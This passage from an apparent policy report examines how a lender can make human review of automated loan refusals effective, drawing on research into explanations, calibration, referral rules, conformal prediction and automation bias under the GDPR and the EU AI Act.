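*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out a flaw in earlier studies that seemed to show a benefit. The AI in those studies was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it improved their results, and the AI alone would have done better still. Bansal, Wu and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people online.

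On the beer reviews, participants who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence got 89% right, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people working alone. Participants who also saw the words behind the recommendation highlighted got 88%, which was not a significant change. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. This did not happen on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there by themselves. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve the overall results either.

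In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for invented patients. An expert panel had rated each drug for each patient from 0 to 1. Clinicians scored 0.357 on average when they saw no recommendation, 0.298 when they saw a wrong recommendation without an explanation, and 0.262 when the wrong recommendation came with a list of the patient features behind it.

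The study shows that wrong advice did harm and that explanations failed to prevent it. The EDPS cites it as a sign that simple explanations may encourage overreliance, but the figures do not support that broader conclusion. Although the score of 0.262 was significantly lower than the score without any recommendation, Jacobs and colleagues do not report a significant difference between 0.262 and 0.298.

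More recent experiments mostly point the same way. The closest to our lender is *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), in which 288 participants each decided eight loan applications with different kinds of help. Feature-based explanations did not improve accuracy over the other kinds. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy and increased reliance on the AI when it was right, although participants found them harder to understand.

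*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations that a large language model wrote in ordinary prose. The 320 participants predicted people's incomes or students' results. Neutral explanations made participants follow the AI more often but did not make them more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. This matters to a lender considering using a language model to explain each refusal in a fluent paragraph.

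*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices. Explanations made participants follow the AI's advice more often, whether or not it was right. Their decisions still became more accurate because the AI was usually right. At the lender, a similar effect might stop reviewers from overturning some correct refusals, but it would not help them find the wrong ones.

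Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants separate assessments based on a car's photographs and its specifications. Participants followed the advice more when the two assessments agreed, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. A lender should therefore check that agreement between two models predicts a correct refusal before showing it to reviewers.

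Most of these participants were online volunteers, who may behave differently from trained loan officers, but expertise does not reliably protect people against biased AI. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses became less accurate by 11.3 percentage points when the AI advising them was systematically biased. Adding image-based explanations made no significant difference to that loss.

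However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. The results may be mixed because some explanations are easier to check than others. Research that Mishra and colleagues cite suggests that people rely on AI more appropriately when they can verify a claim themselves. For example, a loan officer can verify "The credit agency reported a missed payment on 2 March" if it comes with a link to the entry, but cannot verify "Payment history: minus nine points".

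### Confidence and calibration

In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, a confidence figure worked about as well alone as with an explanation. But Cau and Spano found that high stated confidence made people rely on the AI significantly more, so an inflated figure could lead people to rely on it when they shouldn't.

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often the outcomes occur. If it gives each of 100 refusals a 90% chance of being correct, about 90 of them should be correct, and the same should hold for every other probability. The language model that Bansal and colleagues used for the reviews was accurate but poorly calibrated, as neural networks often are. They corrected its scores afterwards with isotonic regression, which uses cases with known answers to match scores to observed frequencies while keeping the cases in the same order.

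*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) proposes calibration as one of the checks for Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers accuracy and robustness. Article 15 itself does not mention calibration, so the lender should ask the software company for calibration results before buying the software.

The lender should also ask what the probability refers to. A credit model normally estimates the chance that an applicant will repay. To decide which refusals a person should review, the lender needs to know the chance that a refusal is wrong under its own criteria. The software company can estimate this from refusals that staff have already examined, ideally a random sample.

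Good calibration alone does not make a confidence estimate useful. If the model gave every refusal a 90% chance of being correct, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 10% of refusals are wrong. But the lender couldn't use that figure to choose which refusals a person should review. The figure would also mislead reviewers about particular groups. In the earlier example, 25% of refusals were wrong among applicants with short credit histories and about 6% among everyone else, so 90% would be too high for the first group and too low for the second.

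### When to refer a case to a person

A system passes difficult cases to a person only if someone has built a mechanism to do so. The EDPS lists the belief that systems will do this by default among common wrong assumptions about oversight.

The basic rule compares costs. The lender should refer a refusal when the expected cost of letting it stand is higher than the cost of a review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the refusal is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong refusal, *R* the cost of a review and *W* the cost of overturning a correct refusal. Let *m* be the share of wrong refusals that reviewers miss, and *f* the share of correct refusals that they overturn. The lender should refer the case if:

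*p* × *L* > *R* + (*p* × *m* × *L*) + ((1 − *p*) × *f* × *W*)

Suppose a wrong loan refusal costs €500, overturning a correct one costs €1,000, and a 20-minute review costs €10. Reviewers miss 30% of wrong refusals and overturn 5% of correct ones. If a refusal has a 20% chance of being wrong, letting it stand costs €100 on average and referring it costs €80 (€10 for the review, €30 for missed errors and €40 for correct refusals overturned), so the lender should refer it. If the chance is only 5%, letting it stand costs €25 and referring it costs €65. The two options cost the same at 15%.

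The result depends heavily on *L*. Most of the cost of a wrong refusal falls on the applicant, who may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. If the lender counts only its own lost profit, it will refer too few cases. Raising *L* from €500 to €2,000 lowers the threshold from 15% to about 4%. Since Article 25 GDPR requires measures that protect people's rights, the lender should include the applicant's loss in *L* and record how it chose the figure.

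The idea goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, who set out the best rule for trading errors against rejected cases in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under Chow's rule, if an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a fixed penalty of *c*, the system should decide only when the most likely answer has a probability of at least 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and *c* = 0.2, where the system decides a case if one answer is more than 80% likely and otherwise passes it on. The lender's rule reduces to Chow's if reviewers never make mistakes.

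*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The lender could use one threshold for refusals and another for approvals.

Another weakness of Chow's rule is that it applies the same penalty to every referral, although reviewers are better at some cases than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer", in which the system accounts for the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses. Their example is a model that is poor at detecting an unpigmented type of skin cancer. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. They proved that the older approach is a special case of learning to defer in which the reviewer's expected error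 is the same for every case.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) state that if all errors are equally serious and review costs nothing, the system should refer a case when the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to be right. The formula can also include the cost of review.

They recommend training the model and the referral rule together. In their example, an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the model is too simple to fit both. If developers train the model alone, they fit it to everyone and it does badly on both groups. If they train it together with the referral rule, it can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. For the lender, this would mean referring the applicants its staff assess most accurately, who are not necessarily the ones the model is least certain about.

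This method needs past cases that record both the reviewer's decision and the correct answer. A team of two reviewers produces few of these, and the results may soon be out of date. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis doesn't cover changes in reviewers' behaviour or limits on their availability. Other researchers are working on those problems, for example in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026).

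*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with limited capacity, where the downside of a referral depends on how busy the reviewers are. At the lender, a review costs €10 when staff are free. When the queue is full, it also keeps staff from examining another applicant's file. If more than 1,000 refusals pass the threshold, the lender should refer those with the largest expected benefit. The software should let the lender adjust the threshold, because the software company doesn't know how many hours its customers have for reviews.

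Referral can also fail when an applicant is unlike anyone in the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the data do not clearly point to one answer, from novelty, where the training data contain few or no similar cases. An applicant near the cut-off is ambiguous. Someone new to the country with only a foreign credit history is novel, and the model may still produce a very high confidence score. The lender therefore needs a separate test for unusual applications. It can also set fixed triggers for referral, such as a payslip that contradicts the declared income. The EDPS gives a similar example for welfare claims.

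### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way of turning a model's scores into referrals with a statistical guarantee. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) applies it to systems that can decline to decide. In a common version, the lender would proceed as follows:

1. It takes 1,000 past applications at random, none of them used to train the model, and has staff establish the correct answer for each.
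2. For each application, it calculates how badly the model's output fitted the correct answer. If the model gave the correct answer a probability of 70%, the misfit is 0.3.
3. It sorts the 1,000 misfits from smallest to largest. For a 95% guarantee, the 951st becomes the limit.
4. For a new application, it keeps every answer whose misfit would be within the limit. This can leave "approve", "refuse", both or neither.
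5. The system decides the application if exactly one answer remains, and otherwise refers it to a person.

The remaining answers are guaranteed to include the correct one for at least 95% of new applications, on average. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will usually leave both answers more often and so refer more cases. The main condition is that the new applications come from the same population as the 1,000 test cases.

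The 95% applies to all applications together, so the error rate among automated decisions can be higher than 5%. Suppose 600 of 1,000 new applications keep both answers. Both answers always include the correct one, so all 50 permitted misses could fall among the 400 applications that the system decides by itself. The error rate for automated decisions would then be 12.5%. A lender told that a system is "95% guaranteed" should ask which cases the percentage covers.

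The guarantee is an average, so it can also fail for a subgroup. If a fifth of applicants have short credit histories, the method could include the correct answer for 83% of them and 98% of everyone else, and still reach 95% overall. The lender can set a separate limit for each group, but it needs enough test cases from each, and someone has to decide in advance which groups matter. Without further assumptions, no method can usefully guarantee the result for every individual.

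Finally, the guarantee can fail when the population changes. If the lender starts advertising to students, or a recession changes what a missed payment means, last year's 1,000 cases no longer represent this year's applicants. The lender has to repeat the first three steps with recent cases. Cases that the system referred are unusually difficult, so the lender shouldn't use only those.

### Referral compared with a random sample

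As in the cost example, the lender's reviewers catch 70% of the wrong refusals they examine and overturn 5% of the correct ones. Suppose also that the model's confidence estimates are informative, so that the 1,000 refusals with the lowest confidence include 200 of the 300 wrong ones.

If staff examine those 1,000, they correct 140 of the 200 wrong refusals and overturn 40 of the 800 correct ones. If they examine a random 1,000, they correct 70 of the 100 wrong refusals and overturn 45 of the 900 correct ones. Referral therefore corrects twice as many errors in the same 333 hours, with slightly fewer new mistakes.

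However, referral alone gives the lender no information about the 100 wrong refusals that the model treated as safe, because, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* describes, the system gets feedback only on the cases it refers. If the model is confidently wrong about people with two jobs, no reviewer will see their files and the fault will continue.

The lender should therefore review some cases at random. Suppose it examines the 900 least certain refusals and 100 picked at random from the other 2,100. If the 200 errors are spread evenly through the 1,000 least certain refusals, staff will correct about 130 errors a month instead of 140. In return, the lender can discover faults that do not show up in the confidence score.

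The lender can't estimate the error rate just by counting reversals in the random cases. In a random sample of 1,000 refusals, these reviewers would overturn 115, which suggests an error rate of 11.5%. The real rate is 10%, and only 70 of the 115 overturned refusals were wrong. A second person should examine the random cases independently.

The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, with more scrutiny of low-confidence cases. It also warns that sampling is retrospective, so the harm may already have happened. The lender can avoid that harm in the cases it examines by choosing them before it sends the letters. People whose cases aren't chosen may still suffer unnoticed errors, which the EDPS also warns about.

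### The refusals that nobody examines

The 2,000 refusals that the referral rule leaves to the software are still solely automated decisions, however good the rule is. They need an exception under Article 22 GDPR, and normally its safeguards, even when the confidence score is 99%, because the test under Article 22 is whether a person was involved, not whether the result was likely to be correct.

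The safeguards also take up review time. If one in ten of the applicants refused without an examination asks for human intervention, staff can again examine about 780 refusals in advance and 220 on request. If the errors are spread as before and wrongly refused applicants are no more likely than others to ask, staff will correct about 119 errors instead of 140.

The table shows what each approach achieves in a month, before any requests for human intervention.

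| Approach | Staff hours | Wrong refusals corrected | Wrong refusals left | Correct refusals overturned | Refusals that need an Article 22 exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examination | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 at random | 333 | 70 | 230 | 45 | 2,000 |
| 900 least certain and 100 at random | 333 | About 130 | About 170 | About 41 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 least certain | 333 | 140 | 160 | 40 | 2,000 |
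| All 3,000 | 1,000 | 210 | 90 | 135 | 0 |

Examining every refusal removes the need for an exception and leaves the fewest wrong refusals. But it produces more mistakes in total than referral (225 compared with 200), because among the other 2,000 refusals, staff would correct only 70 wrong ones and overturn 95 correct ones. The lender might argue that full review is therefore not worthwhile. A data protection authority could answer that a wrong refusal and a wrongly granted loan are different harms, and that the lender should train its reviewers better. If reviewers overturned less than about 3.7% of correct refusals, full review would also produce fewer mistakes in total.

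Hiring more staff is therefore the legally safest option if no exception applies, but the lender should also improve its reviewers' accuracy. It should not simply approve the 1,000 least certain applications. This would correct all 200 wrong refusals among them, but it would also give loans to 800 people who do not meet the criteria, some of whom may be unable to repay.

A readable model is another option, even if it is somewhat less accurate. Suppose a scorecard wrongly refuses 330 applicants instead of 300, and 220 of those errors are among the 1,000 least certain refusals. Reviewers would have to catch about 77% of the errors they see, instead of 70%, to leave no more than 160 wrong refusals. That seems achievable if the scorecard makes omissions obvious, but the experiments on explanations are a reason to test this before switching.

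### Whether referral widens gaps between groups

Referring low-confidence cases to a person may help some groups much more than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested models that decide only when their confidence is above a threshold, on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. For example, a model may learn to recognise fluid around the lungs by the tube that doctors use to treat it, and then miss it in patients who have not yet been treated.

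As the models declined more cases, average accuracy on the remaining cases rose in all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained little or nothing. On photographs of celebrities, that group's accuracy fell. On a language task, declining half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the lowest-accuracy group and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest. The lowest-accuracy group benefited less because the models made many of their mistakes about it with high confidence, so a confidence threshold did not filter out those mistakes.

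The same could happen at the lender. Applicants with short credit histories again account for 600 of the 3,000 refusals and half of the 300 errors. Suppose that only 60 of the 200 errors in the referral queue concern short histories. After review, 108 of the 600 refusals of people with short histories (18%) are still wrong, compared with 52 of the other 2,400 (about 2%). The gap narrows slightly, from about 19 percentage points to 16. But refusals of people with short histories were four times as likely to be wrong as other refusals before the review, and are more than eight times as likely after it.

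Jones and colleagues propose making the model about equally accurate for each group before adding a threshold. When they trained models this way, declining uncertain cases improved the results for every group. But the training method requires a group label for each person in the training data. Labelling people by length of credit history is easy, while labelling them by ethnic origin would require the software company to meet the strict conditions of Article 4a of the AI Act.

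Jones and colleagues measured accuracy only on the cases that the models decided. At the lender, reviewers decide the rest, so the overall effect also depends on them. Madras and colleagues address this by training the referral rule on the results of the whole system, with a penalty for unequal error rates. In experiments with simulated reviewers, some of them biased, this made the combined decisions more accurate, fairer or both. If reviewers are biased against a group, the method may refer fewer applicants from that group to them. That may reduce errors, but it would be hard to defend under the GDPR, because those applicants would get less human involvement on account of their group. The lender should retrain or replace biased reviewers instead.

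A simpler remedy is to reserve review time for the group with the most errors. If staff examine all 600 refusals of people with short histories and 400 of the others at random, they correct about 122 errors a month, compared with 140 under referral by confidence. This nearly closes the gap between the groups, as the share of refusals that are still wrong falls to 7.5% for people with short histories and about 5.5% for everyone else. The lender could recover some of the lost corrections by choosing the other 400 by confidence instead of at random.

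## Interfaces and review procedures: reducing undue reliance on the system

If the lender refers the 1,000 least certain refusals to its reviewers and they still catch 70% of errors, they will correct 140 of the 200 errors among them. If they start to rely too much on the model and catch only 35%, they will correct 70, which is no more than careful reviewers would correct in a random sample of 1,000. The lender then loses the benefit of selecting the least certain cases.

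### Automation bias, justified trust and fear

The EDPS, citing research on aviation, describes two forms of automation bias: people don't look for information that contradicts the computer's answer, or they disregard it when they see it. At the lender, one reviewer might never open the payslips because the model has already recommended refusal. Another might open them, see the second income, and assume there was a good reason for the model to leave it out.

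Frequent agreement does not prove bias, because 90% of the recommended refusals are correct. A reviewer who never made a mistake would confirm 900 of a random 1,000 recommended refusals. The lender's reviewers overturn 115 and confirm 885. If undue reliance halved the share of wrong refusals they catch and changed nothing else, they would confirm 920. The agreement rate would rise by only 3.5 percentage points, although reviewers would miss half of the errors they now catch. To detect undue reliance, the lender has to know how often reviewers overturn the refusals that are wrong.

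A reviewer may see that a refusal is wrong and still confirm it out of fear, because overturning it would mean an argument with a manager. The log entry is the same as for a reviewer who relied too heavily on the system. The EDPS notes that people hesitate to override a system partly because it may later turn out to have been right. Teaching these reviewers about the model's weaknesses won't help, since they have already spotted the error.

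People can also trust a system too little, rejecting its advice even when it is more accurate than they are. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. A lender that only warns its staff against the model may replace undue reliance with algorithm aversion.

### What awareness leaves untouched

Under Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act, a provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that it requires awareness when many of the causes lie in the system's design and the conditions in which people use it. They cite psychological research linking the bias to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability, the social environment and how the interface presents information. A reviewer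 who knows about automation bias may still have too little time to check each file properly.

The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the lender controls the workload, the training and the choice of reviewers. Yet Article 14(4)(b) addresses only the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat it as a duty to notify, which they could meet with a paragraph in the manual. They propose a stricter reading, under which providers should have to check whether their measures work, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Deployers should also have to make overseers aware of automation bias as far as they control its causes, because Article 26(2) requires them to assign competent, trained and supported people.

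This reading fits the purpose of both articles, but a provider facing a fine would point out that the text uses the word "aware". Enforcement would be difficult in any case, because it is rarely possible to tell from a single decision that bias influenced it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities and courts to depend on experts who examine the conditions of review, for example by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. They also want the technical standards for the AI Act to refer to the current state of research, so that providers have to keep up with it.

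There is a little evidence that awareness helps. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, bias fell by 13% in a University of Washington hiring experiment when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious associations with social groups. But Laux and Ruschemeier point out that psychologists still dispute how well this test predicts behaviour, and that automation bias is mainly a problem of attention. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a loan officer will open the payslips.

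### Experiments with wrong or biased advice

The clearest measurement of undue reliance is in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms using a standard set of categories. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

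| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. In addition, 30% of the 40 suggestions were wrong, compared with only 10% of the lender's refusals. It is unclear which way this difference affects the result. Frequent errors could have made the radiologists suspicious, in which case rarer errors would be even harder to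 catch.

In the European Commission's Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed arithmetic task and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

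One group decided alone. Another saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and the Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), reports that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. But the generic AI, which was biased, still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those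 who used the generic AI favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

These findings are compatible, because advice that has a small influence on each decision can still shift the overall result if it always pushes in the same direction. The lender's reviewers may therefore often disagree with the model and still pass on its bias against a particular group. The experiment also suggests that a warning is not enough, since the third group received one. However, the experiment used small sums and short profiles, and a loan officer with a full file has more information.

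### Evidence from systems in use

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence from ordinary work. The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters there search a database for candidates to contact, without seeing names, photographs or gender. Since 2023, the software has first shown them a list of AI recommendations, which they can check or skip.

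Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the corresponding share of men, so a ratio of 1 means parity. If recruiters had contacted the AI's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the AI's list and searched on their own, and 0.85 when they checked the list and then searched for more candidates. When recruiters used the list, the ratio also rose with closer attention, from 0.73 for the candidates they saw to 0.78 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.85 for those they contacted.

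The recruiters clearly corrected part of the AI's imbalance. It is less certain whether the AI's list also made them fairer than they would have been alone, because they chose whether to use it for each vacancy, often based on the vacancy's difficulty and sector. Parity also does not show whether they contacted the most suitable people.

More worrying figures come from Spain, where police have used VioGén since 2007 to score the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. The score helps determine how much protection she gets. According to a 2014 study, officers followed the system in 95% of cases. The EDPS attributes this figure to an external audit, Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which took it from that study. Officials later gave the New York Times a similar figure, according to the newspaper's investigation, reprinted in The Star as *An algorithm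 told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

The 95% figure is hard to interpret. When Eticas examined the system, officers could raise a score but not lower it, so an officer who thought a score was too high had to accept it. The Times also found that 55 of 98 women whose killings were examined in a judicial review had received a negligible or low score. That is a smaller share than the roughly 87% of active cases with such scores in 2021, according to statistics Eticas reproduces, so the system did distinguish between levels of risk to some extent. To tell automation bias from justified trust, one would need to know how often officers raised the scores of women who were later attacked, and none of these figures shows that.

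Spain has since updated the system, and the new version, VioGén 2, can no longer classify a woman as facing no risk (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). This seems sensible, because "no risk" is the result most likely to persuade a busy officer to stop asking questions.

Agreement was even higher in Poland, but apparently for other reasons. From 2014 to 2019, employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. The main reason was lack of time, though clerks also feared repercussions from their supervisors. An article from HIIG, a German internet research institute, adds that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category. According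 to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. A clerk in such an office might therefore have confirmed every profile without trusting the algorithm.

### Judgement before the recommendation

A lender can reduce the model's influence by showing its recommendation only after the reviewer has assessed the application. The reviewer first sees the application and the credit report, without the score, and records whether the applicant meets the lender's criteria and which fact was decisive. The software then shows the recommendation and its reasons, and the reviewer makes a final decision.

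The EDPS says that delaying the output can reduce automation bias, as in radiology, where some clinicians make an initial judgement before they see the AI's. It suggests this for tasks that are not urgent, which include most loan refusals, but gives no figures for its effect. Jobindex is a partial counterexample, since recruiters there saw the AI's list first and then found the most balanced set of candidates in their own search. However, a loan reviewer is probably easier to sway than a recruiter, because the reviewer has to choose between two answers while a recruiter can add people to a list.

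The method also helps the lender find out why reviewers miss errors. Suppose they recognise 140 of the 200 wrong refusals before they see the recommendation, but overturn only 70. They must have deferred to the model in the other 70 cases, and the lender can ask them why. If they found the model's reasons convincing, the lender needs to change how those reasons are presented. If they were afraid of being blamed, the problem lies with management. If they instead recognised only 70 before seeing the recommendation, the lender should look at the files, training and time they are given.

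If the review queue contains only recommended refusals, hiding the recommendation achieves nothing, because reviewers already know what it is. The queue must also include applications that the model would approve. If these make up 200 of the 1,000 cases, staff examine only 800 refusals, but they can also notice loans that the lender should not grant.

The EDPS warns that even the colours on a screen can lead people to accept a decision hastily, and that too much information overloads them. The lender should avoid a red "refuse" label at the top of the page and a preselected "confirm" button. It would be better to give the most space to facts that the model handles badly. Another article from HIIG, on human review in lending, gives as examples property that could serve as collateral and a temporary drop in income because of parental benefits.

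### Enough time for each case

If reviewers gave each of the 3,000 refusals just under seven minutes, they would see all 300 errors instead of 200. They would need to catch about 47% of them to correct 140, the number careful reviewers correct when they check only the 1,000 least certain refusals. If they caught 35%, they would correct 105.

Whether reviewers could catch 47% of the errors in a third of the time depends on the type of error. In six minutes, a reviewer can spot a misplaced comma but can't ask an applicant for an employment contract and read it. The EDPS similarly notes that checking whether a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. It also cites research suggesting that time pressure worsens automation bias. Eticas mentions reports that Spanish officers relied more on VioGén when the pandemic increased their workload. Rushed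 reviewers would also see far more correct refusals. If they overturned 5% of these, they would grant 135 loans by mistake instead of 40.

In four workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases, or on mistakes they could expect from knowing the AI's strengths and weaknesses. The groups were small and the study did not measure how many errors participants caught, but their experience supports giving reviewers fewer cases and telling them where the model tends to fail.

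Even if the software limits how many cases a reviewer gets each day, it should not show a running count of closed files, which would encourage the reviewer to work faster. Blocking the "confirm" button for the first ten minutes is a poor substitute, because the reviewer can spend those minutes on something else.

### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

Many systems require an explanation only when the reviewer disagrees with the output. The EDPS mentions that overseers may have to give an explanation when they reject an output. If a reviewer can confirm a refusal with one click but needs five minutes of writing to overturn it, agreeing is easier, and a reviewer who is unsure will tend to agree.

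The lender should therefore require reviewers to give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the model. To confirm a refusal, the reviewer would name the criterion that the applicant fails and select the entry in the file that proves it. "I agree with the model" would not count as a reason. The form should be short and specific, because people soon start pasting the same sentence into a large empty text box.

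The evidence for requiring written reasons for agreement is indirect. In the Radiological Society of North America's article *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests that making people feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier also list accountability among the factors that influence it. Neither source reports a test of written reasons. Still, a small improvement in the catch rate would offset the extra time. If the measure adds two minutes to each case, staff examine about 909 refusals a month instead of 1,000. If undue reliance had cut their catch rate to 35%, raising it to 39% would let them catch at least as many errors as before.

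### Planted test cases

People find it hard to stay alert when errors are rare. Kaya and Bogers mention a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a higher-quality AI, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel". If a lender improves its model, its reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

Airport security uses Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons or explosives into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times. The software immediately tells screeners whether they found or missed the item. The EDPS recommends the idea as a way to keep overseers attentive, although it doesn't report how much the technique improves detection.

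At the lender, a planted case would be an application for which experienced staff have already worked out the correct answer. It might show a second income that the model ignored, or a missed payment that belongs to someone else. The reviewer decides it like any other case, and the software then shows that it was a test and what they overlooked. One planted case per reviewer per day comes to about 40 a month, which leaves time for 960 real ones.

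These cases need careful preparation:

- They must look like real applications. If every test involves a misplaced comma, reviewers will learn to look for commas.
- Some should be correct refusals. If every test is a wrong refusal, reviewers may learn to overturn whenever they are in doubt.
- They must not contain a recognisable person's data or lead to a letter or an entry in a customer's record.
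- Reviewers should know that the lender uses tests, and that it uses the results for training and not to set their pay.

Including correct refusals matters because efforts to reduce over-reliance can make reviewers distrust the system too much. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the AI Act, which names only over-reliance, may encourage providers to design systems whose outputs people reject too often. If the lender's reviewers became so suspicious that they overturned 15% of the correct refusals in the queue instead of 5%, they would approve 120 people who do not meet the criteria instead of 40.

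Tests can also be part of initial training. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias. Many software demonstrations instead show only the system's successes. A software company that shows new reviewers ten cases the model got right recreates the opening of the radiology experiment, in which ten correct suggestions came before the wrong ones.

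### A second reviewer

Another common safeguard is to have two people check the same case, which the EDPS calls the "four-eyes principle". In a sequential procedure, one person decides and another then confirms or challenges the decision. In a parallel procedure, each decides without knowing the other's answer. The sequential version suits cases where there is time for reflection, but the second person may be inclined to agree with their colleague as well as to accept the system's recommendation. The parallel version avoids the colleague's influence, but the system's recommendation can still influence both reviewers if they both see it.

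If two reviewers each catch 70% of wrong refusals and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will catch 91%. In practice, the figure will be lower because people tend to miss the same things. If a file doesn't mention an applicant's second job, neither reviewer will find it. The lender also needs a rule for disagreements, such as asking a third person.

Article 14(5) of the AI Act bars deployers of remote biometric identification systems from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. If a camera system matches a stadium visitor with a person on a watch list, for instance, a guard may not turn the visitor away because of the match alone. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the areas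 where a false match can do the most harm.

The word "separately" suggests that each person must form their own judgement, so having a second person merely countersign would not satisfy the rule. The Act does not expressly require them to work without seeing each other's answers, but a careful deployer would still ensure this by having the software record both answers before revealing either.

Credit scoring is not subject to this rule, and the lender would gain little from applying it to every refusal. Two full examinations take 40 minutes, so staff could cover only 500 refusals. With 100 errors among them and a combined catch rate of 91%, staff would correct 91 errors, compared with 140 if each person examined different cases. Second reviews make more sense for a few difficult cases and for the random cases the lender uses to estimate its error rate.

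The table compares the resources each procedure requires. It assumes that the 200 errors are spread evenly through the 1,000 least certain refusals, and shows the share of errors in the reviewed cases that reviewers must catch to correct 70.

| Procedure | Refusals examined in 333 hours | Wrong refusals among them | Catch rate needed to correct 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
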